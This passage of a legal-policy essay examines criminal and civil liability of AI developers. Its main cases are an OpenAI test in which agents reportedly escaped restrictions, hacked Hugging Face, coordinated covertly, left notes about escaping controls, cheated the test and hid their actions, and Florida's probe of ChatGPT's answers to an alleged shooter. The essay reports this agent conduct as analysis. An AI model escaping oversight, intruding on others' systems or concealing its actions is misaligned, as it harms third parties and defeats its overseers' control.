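The company can therefore expect an intrusion at some point, even though each test will probably be safe. Courts rarely treat that statistical expectation as knowledge. For example, a builder of skyscrapers may be almost sure that some worker will eventually fall and die, but the builder doesn't knowingly kill that worker.

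Repeated incidents are much better evidence of recklessness or negligence than of intent, since both concern risks. Legal experts quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say that more frequent intrusions would make it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable. That would help someone suing for negligence, but it wouldn't prove the intentional access that the hacking law requires.

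Prosecutors could also use the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one strongly suspects can count as knowing it. Alston & Bird suggest this might apply to a company that deploys highly capable agents and avoids asking how they complete their tasks. It would not apply to a company that monitored its agents and missed something.

If liability depends on what a company knows, companies have a reason not to look for intrusions, and Anthropic found its intrusions only because it looked. The doctrine of wilful blindness weakens that incentive, though a company that never suspected anything would still escape liability. Companies face a similar dilemma over written records. Cohen and colleagues advise them to document their reasons for every reduction in safeguards, but such a record could show either that the company was careful or that its staff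 had recognised the danger and gone ahead.

### Subpoenas, lawsuits and a Senate hearing

State governments reacted first. On 4 August, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, and specifically asked for any notes an agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama issued a subpoena under its consumer-protection laws on 24 August. California also served one (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*), as did Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company a year earlier (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

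Hugging Face chose not to sue and worked with OpenAI to repair the damage. This was sensible for a smaller company that depends on good relations with AI developers, but it shows a weakness of civil liability. A victim with commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the wrongdoer might not bring the most obvious claim.

On 29 September a campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that the intrusion broke the state's computer-access law. LASST seeks no damages, only an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". LASST will probably have to show that it is entitled to sue over an attack on someone else. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has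 warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

The next day, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on rogue AI agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the senators that if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the incident, the result would read like a criminal indictment with a confession. He did not conclude that OpenAI was guilty. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports his warning that hacking laws require proof of intent, a standard written for people.

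Ohm's main proposals were civil. He wanted developers to be strictly liable when an AI-related attack causes death or serious injury. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he also suggested giving consumers a right to sue under the hacking law. That law already lets victims sue, but only over a violation, so they must prove intentional access just as a prosecutor must. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

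California's lawsuit of 16 November is the most serious case so far. The state accuses OpenAI of endangering the public and deceiving people about its safety precautions. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Giving up those profits could cost OpenAI far more than a criminal fine for hacking. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

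California also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), Smalley quotes the complaint's description of OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" and "self-serving blog posts". An incomplete answer is not necessarily a lie, but prosecutors charged Boeing, General Motors and Cruise over what they told regulators or withheld from them. If the Hugging Face affair ever leads to criminal charges, OpenAI's dealings with investigators could be easier to prosecute than the intrusion.

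Mills wrote on 13 October that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges, and they appear to have filed none by early December. OpenAI does not appear to have settled with any state. The FBI had not announced an investigation as of late September, though Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone in AI who broke criminal law.

### Three proposals to change the criminal law

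The law professor Mihailis Diamantis, who has argued that the United States has no corporate criminal law, wants courts or Congress to attribute an AI system's acts to the company behind it. Darryl Slabe, a former policy adviser in Australia, summarises this idea in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) and proposes a new offence of failing to prevent harm. Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy have put forward a third proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act. 葉 (2026) describes its main provisions in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* ("US senators promote AI agent liability bill to guard against malicious automated attacks").

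| | Diamantis | Slabe | Hawley and Murphy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prosecutors must prove | The company controlled the AI system and benefited from what it did, and the conduct was a crime | The system caused harm above a set threshold, and the company developed and deployed it | The agent hacked someone; for a developer, also that it lacked reasonable safeguards |
| Fault required | Whatever the crime requires, inferred from a pattern of harmful conduct | None for prosecutors to prove | Developer: knew or should have known that the agent could hack. Operator: knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage |
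| Defence | None based on good safeguards | The company proves reasonable precautions and due diligence | Disputing that the safeguards were inadequate |

The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so a new one could not apply to the events of July. If a court adopted Diamantis's rule in a case about those events, OpenAI could object that it had no fair warning. The intrusion is still a good test of how each proposal would work.

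### Treating the agent's acts as the company's

Diamantis's proposal needs no new offence. If a company's AI system counted as its employee, prosecutors could use existing criminal laws, including those on hacking and fraud.

Slabe mainly objects that most crimes require a state of mind, which an AI system lacks. Diamantis would infer one from a pattern of harmful conduct. A court might accept that reasoning after many similar incidents, but a single disaster might provide no pattern. Establishing what thousands of agents did is also slow and expensive, as METR's work on this intrusion showed.

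Slabe also objects that the rule ignores a company's precautions. Existing law already does this when an employee commits a crime, and in the economic model a large enough fine encourages companies to take precautions even if they are no defence. The objection is stronger where a conviction is meant to express blame, because careful and careless companies would be condemned alike.

Under this rule, intent would be fairly easy to prove in the July intrusion. Hundreds of agents worked together for days and tried to hide what they had done, which would be strong evidence of guilt if they were employees. Control and benefit would be harder to prove. OpenAI ran the test and could presumably have stopped it, but the agents had escaped its restrictions. They were also cheating, and a company gains little from false test results. OpenAI could compare them to an employee who steals an exam paper to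 impress the boss. Prosecutors would reply that the testing programme as a whole served OpenAI's business. The outcome would depend on how a court or Congress defined "control" and "benefit".

### A failure-to-prevent offence

Slabe's model is section 199 of Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. The organisation escapes conviction if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Britain first used this structure for bribery in a 2010 act and extended it to tax evasion in 2017. The fraud offence took effect in September 2025.

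Slabe changes the British model, which requires that a person first commit fraud and do so dishonestly. Under Slabe's offence, the AI system only has to cause serious harm, so nobody has to decide whether it had a guilty mind. The company is liable for its own failure to prevent the harm. Slabe calls this a negligence offence in substance, with the burden of proof reversed. The closest US precedent is the crime of wilfully failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, which was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024, though wilfulness is a much higher standard than negligence.

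Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, goes further and proposes strict-liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. Krook's reason is the "responsibility gap", which arises when an autonomous machine causes harm that nobody could have foreseen or controlled. Slabe would keep strict liability mainly for civil claims and for simple duties such as reporting deadlines, because convicting a company that had done everything right would make a conviction mean less. This argument is persuasive for serious crimes, but a fine without a conviction could still make a careful company pay for the harm.

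A more difficult problem with Slabe's offence is that nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable precaution. Banks have had decades of guidance on preventing financial crime, while AI developers are still learning how to contain their agents. Slabe writes that a responsible lab "would have little to worry about", but a company can't be sure of that if a jury will define the standard after the accident. In 2018, in the first contested trial under Britain's bribery offence, the jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm that had reported the bribery itself and argued that its procedures were adequate. Larger companies have usually settled, as Airbus did in 2020 when it agreed to pay €991 million in Britain under a deferred prosecution agreement.

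Slabe defines deployment to include internal use, so this offence could apply to the July events even though OpenAI had not released the agents to the public. It is less clear whether the harm would qualify, because a threshold high enough to exclude minor incidents might also exclude a break-in that injured nobody. If the harm did qualify, OpenAI would have to defend its precautions. It could argue that a hacking test needs reduced safeguards and that it had built a closed environment. Prosecutors would ask why nobody stopped the agents in the two days between their escape and the attack on Hugging Face, or noticed more than a thousand of them using a message board.

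OpenAI might also point out that other leading developers had similar failures, which would help it but should not settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

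Slabe expects few convictions and hopes the threat of a public trial would change how companies behave. South Korea's record with its workplace safety act is a reason for caution about that hope. Slabe doesn't specify how large the fines should be. A company would have to weigh the stigma of conviction, and any court order to withdraw a model, against the profit from moving quickly.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

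Hawley and Murphy announced their bill on 1 October, the day after the hearing. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they had introduced it, but LaCasse describes only plans to do so. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could enforce it. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

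The bill would replace the requirement of intentional access with two conditions for developers, that the company knew or should have known its agent could hack and that it lacked reasonable safeguards. Every leading developer now tests its models for hacking skills, so the first condition will nearly always be met. A case would therefore depend on the safeguards, as under Slabe's offence. In an ordinary criminal case, however, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the safeguards were inadequate, rather than the company having to prove that they were adequate. This is fairer to defendants and makes convictions harder, especially when the company holds most of the evidence.

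"Should have known" describes negligence, which is a weak basis for sending someone to prison. The bill would make a developer's carelessness a crime under a statute written for deliberate intruders. Congress could avoid much of this problem by fining negligent companies and reserving prison for people who knew of the danger. Bailey is unsure that amending the act to cover AI agents would help, because computer-crime laws are meant to be neutral between technologies.

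OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents in July. As the developer, it knew that they could hack, because it was testing that ability. Convicting it in that role would therefore depend on how the court judged the closed environment, the monitoring and the decision to reduce other safeguards. The case against it as the operator would be weaker if prosecutors had to prove it knew that the agents would cause damage. Roll Call describes the operator's fault as reckless deployment, which would be easier to prove.

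Like the other federal AI bills, this one does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

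## Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

Florida prosecutors are investigating whether OpenAI is criminally responsible for a mass shooting because its chatbot, ChatGPT, answered questions from the alleged gunman. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have charged the company. Helping someone commit murder is a crime only if the helper intends the murder, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended it. Florida is also suing OpenAI in civil court, where it has to prove much less and could obtain far more money.

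### The shooting and the subpoena

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student, with first-degree murder and intend to seek the death penalty. On 21 April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed Ikner's chats with ChatGPT. Uthmeier said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

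In its civil suit (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026), the state later described some of the chats, relying partly on a lawsuit by a victim's widow. Ikner allegedly asked ChatGPT how many people he would have to kill to become notorious and when the student union was busiest. Minutes before the shooting, according to the state, ChatGPT explained how to operate the handgun.

Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for organisation charts for three dates, a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT, and the company's public statements about the shooting.

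OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available on the internet and had not encouraged anything illegal (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). The company also said it had volunteered information to the police.

Uthmeier's office then widened the investigation to include the killings of two University of South Florida doctoral students because the suspect had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. The investigation was still open on 8 September, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026).

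### Whether OpenAI could be an accomplice

In Florida, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Under the state's standard jury instructions, the helper must have consciously intended the crime to happen, and must have said or done something that was meant to help, and did help, the person commit it.

OpenAI can't avoid the second condition just because software wrote the answers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger misinformed about a discount by the airline's website chatbot, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But that was a small civil claim. To convict OpenAI of a crime, prosecutors could point to the employees who designed, trained and released ChatGPT, but they would have to prove that those employees had the required intent.

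The case is weakest on intent. OpenAI's staff may have known that some users would ask for help with violence, but that is very different from wanting Ikner to kill anyone. There is no public evidence that any employee read the chats before the shooting. Uthmeier seems aware of the problem. *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) quotes him asking about OpenAI's executives, "What intentionality was there? How aware were they" of the crimes?

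The US Supreme Court took a narrow view of liability for aiding in a similar case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding the Islamic State, which used their platforms to recruit. The Court unanimously ruled for the companies because they had treated the group much like any other user and had not consciously taken part in the attack. The case was civil and does not bind Florida's criminal courts, but the Court drew on the criminal law of complicity. Florida could answer that ChatGPT writes its own replies, whereas the platforms mostly carried other people's posts. That difference makes OpenAI's involvement more active, but it does not show that OpenAI intended to help anyone commit a crime.

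OpenAI's point that the information was public carries limited weight, because public information can still help someone commit a crime. A friend who looks up a bank's opening hours for a robber is an accomplice if he wants the robbery to succeed, even though anyone could have looked them up. ChatGPT can also do more than a search engine, because it combines facts and fits them to the user's situation. The state alleges that ChatGPT told Ikner about a niche ammunition product without asking why he might need it. A jury could well find that such answers helped him. But the fact that the information was ordinary does support OpenAI on intent, since a company whose chatbot answers millions of harmless questions about guns and campuses is probably not trying to promote murder.

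### Manslaughter as an alternative

Prosecutors would not need to prove that intent if they charged manslaughter by culpable negligence. In Florida, this charge requires more than ordinary carelessness. The defendant must have shown reckless disregard for human life by doing something they knew, or reasonably should have known, was likely to cause death or serious injury. The subpoena fits this charge better than complicity, because OpenAI's policies on threats would show what precautions it took.

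The state would still have to prove that OpenAI's negligence caused the deaths, even though Ikner allegedly chose to fire the gun. Another person's deliberate crime often, but not always, breaks the chain of causation. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their teenage son killed four students at his school. The Crumbleys had given him access to a gun and ignored signs that he was dangerous. However, they knew the boy, while OpenAI's staff may not have noticed Ikner at all, and would have known him only as one account among hundreds of millions.

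Uthmeier argues that the questions should at least have led OpenAI to alert the police, but dangerous users are hard to identify. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning an attack, and a monitoring program catches 90% of those but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag 450 attackers and about 50,000 innocent people, more than 100 false alarms for each attacker. Human reviewers could remove many of the false alarms, and Ikner's questions were unusually specific, but failing to identify one user is still weak evidence of recklessness.

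The state has a better argument about the answers themselves. OpenAI loses almost nothing if ChatGPT refuses to tell a user how many victims would attract national attention, even if the user is only curious. If internal documents showed that managers knew ChatGPT often helped people plan attacks and rejected a cheap fix, a manslaughter charge would become much more plausible. Without such documents, I would be surprised if the charge succeeded.

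### Free speech and platform immunity

OpenAI could also argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is both intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it was speech at an early stage of a case about a teenager who killed himself after using another company's chatbot.

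Even if the answers are speech, the Constitution does not protect everyone who gives instructions to a criminal. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual the killer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI would not concede that, so the free-speech defence also depends largely on intent.

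Platform immunity looks like a weaker defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides. It has an exception for federal criminal law but none for state criminal law, so it can block a state prosecution. However, ChatGPT generates its own answers, so it would be hard for OpenAI to argue that someone else provided them.

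### The civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. It mainly claims that they deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety and treated children unfairly. The state also alleges negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. The table compares the consumer-protection claims with the two possible criminal charges.

| | Complicity in murder | Manslaughter by culpable negligence | Deceptive or unfair practices (civil) |
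|---|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Conscious intent that the murder happen | Reckless disregard for human life | None for an injunction; "knew or should have known" for a penalty |
| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not |
| Link to the shooting | OpenAI helped the gunman | OpenAI caused the deaths | None needed |
| Maximum fine or penalty | None under Florida's general law on fines, which excludes capital crimes | $10,000, or double the gain or the victims' financial loss | $10,000 per wilful violation |

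The fixed maximum fine for manslaughter is $10,000, the same as the civil penalty for misleading one customer. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted misleading each of a million users as a separate violation, the maximum civil penalty would be $10 billion, though the court would probably award far less. Florida also wants damages, including punitive damages, and permanent court orders to stop the practices.

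To hold Altman personally liable, the state must connect him to the misconduct. It alleges that he chooses which features go into production and that he pushed out the GPT-4o model without enough safety review. Proving that would be much easier than proving that he intended a murder. The evidence is still thin, since the complaint draws largely on news articles and other public reports, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Florida lawsuit accuses OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman of endangering children*.

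Florida did not have to finish its criminal investigation before suing. US law generally lets a government pursue civil and criminal cases over the same conduct at the same time, provided it doesn't bring the civil case merely to collect evidence for the criminal one. Ordinary civil penalties do not count as criminal punishment, so the ban on trying someone twice rarely applies. Anything Altman says under oath in the civil suit could help prosecutors. Unlike a company, he has a right to refuse to answer, but a civil court may hold his silence against him.

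OpenAI moved Florida's suit to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September a judge sent it back to state court for lack of federal jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports the state's argument that OpenAI had called for such limits and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". The state's evidence included the Hugging Face intrusion. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it wants policies covering "the entire AI industry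 — not just one company". That is a reasonable objection to making national AI policy in a county court, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled its customers. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

Other states have also chosen civil law. In June, several sent OpenAI a joint subpoena about user safety (Condon, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026), and by October at least two had sued the company (International Business Times, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children*, 2026).

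### The French investigation of X and Grok

French prosecutors have gone further against X, Elon Musk's social media platform, and its chatbot, Grok. Morales (2026) reports in *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X* ("French justice summons Musk and searches X's offices") that their investigation began in early 2025 after members of parliament complained. The investigation first concerned suspected manipulation of X's algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data, both offences under France's computer-crime laws.

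In January 2026, two legislators reported that Grok had produced thousands of non-consensual sexual deepfakes, and prosecutors added the deepfakes to the case. The offence carries two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to the Hungarian technology site itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében* ("France opens investigation into deepfakes of women undressed by AI"). French law allows companies to be fined up to five times as much as individuals, so X would face at most €300,000 for one such offence.

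On 3 February, French police and Europol, the EU's police agency, searched X's Paris office. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the investigation also covered Grok's posts denying the Holocaust, which is a crime in France. X has denied wrongdoing. Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear.

Prosecutors then opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. They asked the judges to place X, its AI affiliate xAI, Musk and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). If the suspects ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant with the same effect as formal investigation. Formal investigation requires serious or consistent evidence that the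 suspect took part in an offence, but it is not a conviction, and the judges may still drop the case. In late August, Johanna Brousse, head of the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026). The judges do not appear to have done so by early December.

The French case differs from Florida's mainly in the kind of output. ChatGPT's answers about guns and crowds were not illegal in themselves, but a sexual deepfake or a Holocaust denial can be, so French prosecutors don't have to connect Grok to a later crime by one of its users. They still have to attribute the offences to the companies, which are generally guilty only through their governing bodies or representatives, and they have to show intent for most of the offences. Complaints about the deepfakes would help show intent, because a company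 that lets its chatbot continue after such complaints can't easily claim ignorance.

### What an investigation can do without a conviction

A criminal investigation can force a company to hand over documents and identify the people who made decisions. Like the civil suit, it can also worry investors before a stock market listing. X restricted Grok's editing of photos of real people in January 2026, less than two weeks after French prosecutors began investigating deepfakes made with Grok. Regulators in several other countries were also pressing X, so the French investigation was only part of the reason for the change.

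This pressure does not depend on a strong case, so it is open to abuse. Uthmeier was running for election in November 2026 and had a political reason to announce an investigation whether or not it would lead to charges. A prosecutor can leave a company under suspicion for years without proving anything. French investigating judges provide some check on this, since they are independent of the prosecutor and must look for evidence both for and against guilt.

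A conviction would publicly condemn the company and set a precedent that other AI developers would have to consider. But Florida's existing fines would barely affect OpenAI, and Uthmeier has acknowledged that the state can't imprison a company.

On 8 September Uthmeier proposed a law on crimes involving AI. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that it would make a company liable if it owns, controls or distributes an AI product that takes part in a crime. The penalties would include suspending the company's business in Florida, which is much heavier than the current fines. However, Uthmeier's office has not specified what the company would have to know or intend. If the law required neither knowledge nor intent, a careful developer could be guilty whenever a user found a way around its safeguards. The new offence also could not apply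 retroactively to the Florida State University shooting.

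## What the cases share, and the choices for an AI safety law

Prosecutors charged a company in five of the eight cases in the table. In four of the five, they accused the company of deceiving a regulator or its customers. The Aricell battery fire in South Korea was the only case in which they charged a company for the danger itself.

| Case | Harm | First major sanction | Offence charged | Defendants | Time to outcome |
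|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | 346 deaths | Grounding by the FAA | Conspiracy to defraud the regulator | Boeing; one pilot, acquitted of wire fraud | 7 years from the first crash |
| Volkswagen diesels | Illegal emissions from about 590,000 US cars | Civil settlement to buy back cars | Fraud conspiracy, obstruction, false import statements | Volkswagen and several employees | 18 months from exposure to the company's plea |
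| GM ignition switch | 124 deaths accepted by GM's fund | $35 million fine from NHTSA | Concealing facts from NHTSA, wire fraud | GM only | 19 months from recall to agreement |
| Uber crash | 1 death | Arizona's suspension of testing | Negligent homicide, reduced to endangerment | The safety operator | 5 years 4 months |
| Cruise crash | 1 serious injury | California's suspension of permits | Providing a false record | Cruise only | 13 months |
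| Aricell fire | 23 deaths | Prison sentences for managers | Neglect of safety duties, negligence | Aricell and its managers | 2 years 4 months |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Break-in, no known injuries | None yet; civil suits pending | None | None | Open after almost 5 months |
| Florida State University shooting | 2 deaths, 6 wounded | None against OpenAI yet; civil suit pending | None against OpenAI | Only the alleged gunman | Open after 19 months |

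Eight prominent cases suggest what prosecutors look for, but can't show how often they act. In the US cases, prosecutors charged companies only with deception, but investigations usually began because a product was dangerous. If GM's switch had killed nobody, prosecutors would probably never have examined what GM told its regulator. Volkswagen is an exception, since nobody could link its cars to a particular death.

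One reason for the pattern is that US law seldom makes it a crime to put a dangerous product into use. South Korean law does, and prosecutors used it against Aricell's chief executive. But this doesn't explain every case, since Arizona had homicide laws when Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg, and prosecutors still charged only the safety operator. Another reason is that a lie is easier to prove than recklessness, because prosecutors can compare what a company told the regulator with the company's own records, and the jury doesn't have to decide how safe a new technology should have been.

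Deception does not always lead to charges either. Federal prosecutors investigated Tesla's claims about Autopilot but do not appear to have charged the company.

The authorities that control permits acted fastest, usually within days or weeks of a crash, while the quickest criminal outcome took 13 months. But a power to act quickly helps only if the regulator recognises the danger. The FAA did not ground the 737 MAX until after a second crash, more than four months after the first.

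### Chip smuggling, where prosecution already works

Criminal law plays a much larger part in US controls on exporting advanced AI chips to China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases in which people used shell companies and false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California company owner accused of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million.

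In a larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert AI technology worth about $2.5 billion to China, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Super Micro does not appear to face charges.

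These cases are easier to prove because the law forbids a specific act. Anyone who wilfully exports a controlled chip without the required licence can go to prison for up to 20 years. Prosecutors must show that the chip went abroad, that there was no licence, and that the defendant knew the export was unlawful. They don't have to show that the chip harmed anyone or that a careful company would have behaved differently. Serial numbers and shipping records also provide evidence of where chips and servers went.

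Smugglers' efforts to hide what they are doing can prove they knew it was illegal. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, describes surveillance footage that allegedly shows Sun and an accomplice using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers, which they then put on dummy servers to fool inspectors. The smuggling cases also involve plenty of deception, but knowingly exporting the chips without a licence would be a crime even if the exporter did it openly.

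An AI law could use the same approach by making it a crime to knowingly release a model without a required licence or test. This would be much easier to prove than a failure to take "reasonable" precautions. Unlike with chip controls, though, a developer could comply with the letter of the law by running the required test badly, so someone would have to set standards for the test and check the results.

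### Fines scaled to turnover or harm

Suppose a law requires a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The developer skips the test, releases the model early and gains $100 million. The maximum fine would be $1 million under a fixed cap like the one in California's SB 53, or $600 million under a cap of 3% of turnover, like the one in the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. The table shows each maximum multiplied by the chance that the developer has to pay it.

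| Chance of paying | Expected penalty, $1 million maximum | Expected penalty, 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $60 million |
| 20% | $200,000 | $120 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $300 million |

At a 10% chance of being caught, skipping the test pays under both regimes. At 20%, it no longer pays under the turnover rule, because the expected penalty is larger than the $100 million gain. The break-even chance is $100 million ÷ $600 million, or about 17%. Under the fixed maximum, better detection makes no difference, because even a developer certain to be caught would keep $99 million.

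But regulators seldom impose the maximum. If this one imposed a quarter of it, $150 million, the chance of paying would have to exceed 67%.

Detection could come from several sources. If an inspector, an outside auditor and a whistleblower each had an independent 10% chance of exposing the skipped test, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

That is enough to deter the developer if the regulator imposes the full 3%. Tripling the fine would raise the expected penalty slightly more, but better detection may also let the regulator learn about the skipped test before the model hurts anyone.

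Turnover shows roughly what a company can pay, but not how dangerous its conduct was. A start-up with almost no revenue could release a dangerous model and face a trivial fine unless the law also set a fixed amount. Fines based on harm fit the economic model better, but they don't work for a skipped test that causes no harm. The best maximum fine would probably be a share of turnover, a multiple of the gain or a multiple of the harm, whichever is highest.

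A large maximum fine also has little effect if the regulator can't collect what it imposes. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires websites and apps to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful material. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Ofcom, *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance*, 2024). Ofcom told a parliamentary committee in a letter that by 6 October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million (Griffiths, *Online Safety Act*, 2026). Only two providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

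Ofcom's early targets were mostly small foreign sites with no British assets. Griffiths expects large companies to be more likely to pay, which is reasonable because Ofcom can seize assets in Britain through the courts. The leading AI developers are more like those large companies than like the sites Ofcom has fined. But a small foreign company that offers a modified version of someone else's model could be as hard to collect fines from as a small foreign pornography site.

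### Power to suspend deployment

A regulator that can suspend a model doesn't need to collect a fine. If the developer in the example earns half its revenue from the model, it would lose about $27 million in revenue for each day of suspension. After four days, the lost revenue would exceed the $100 million it gained by skipping the test, though it would lose less in profit because it would also spend less on computing. A suspension can also prevent harm while the regulator investigates.

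The main objection to suspending a model is that it would hurt everyone who relies on it, including hospitals and businesses that have done nothing wrong. The more people use a model, the more reluctant a regulator will be to switch it off. A partial restriction, like California's ban on Waymo's driverless cars using freeways, reduces this problem. An AI regulator could, for example, block a model from running code on outside systems while letting it answer questions.

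A government could also abuse the power by using it against a company whose politics it dislikes, so the law should require the government to publish its reasons and allow a quick appeal.

The British system shows how procedural limits can make such a power slow. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom must ask a court for "business disruption measures", which can make other companies stop providing services to a website or block access to it. Griffiths explains that Ofcom can get such an order only if a breach is continuing, and that an unpaid fine alone isn't enough. Even an interim order requires almost as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggests lowering that threshold and letting Ofcom order urgent action itself.

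For AI, it would make more sense to let the regulator act first, for a short fixed period, and have a court review the decision afterwards. The power should also cover testing and internal use, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. It would be of little use for models whose weights anyone can download, because the regulator could suspend the developer's own service but could not stop people from running copies they had already downloaded.

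### Strict liability and damages for near misses

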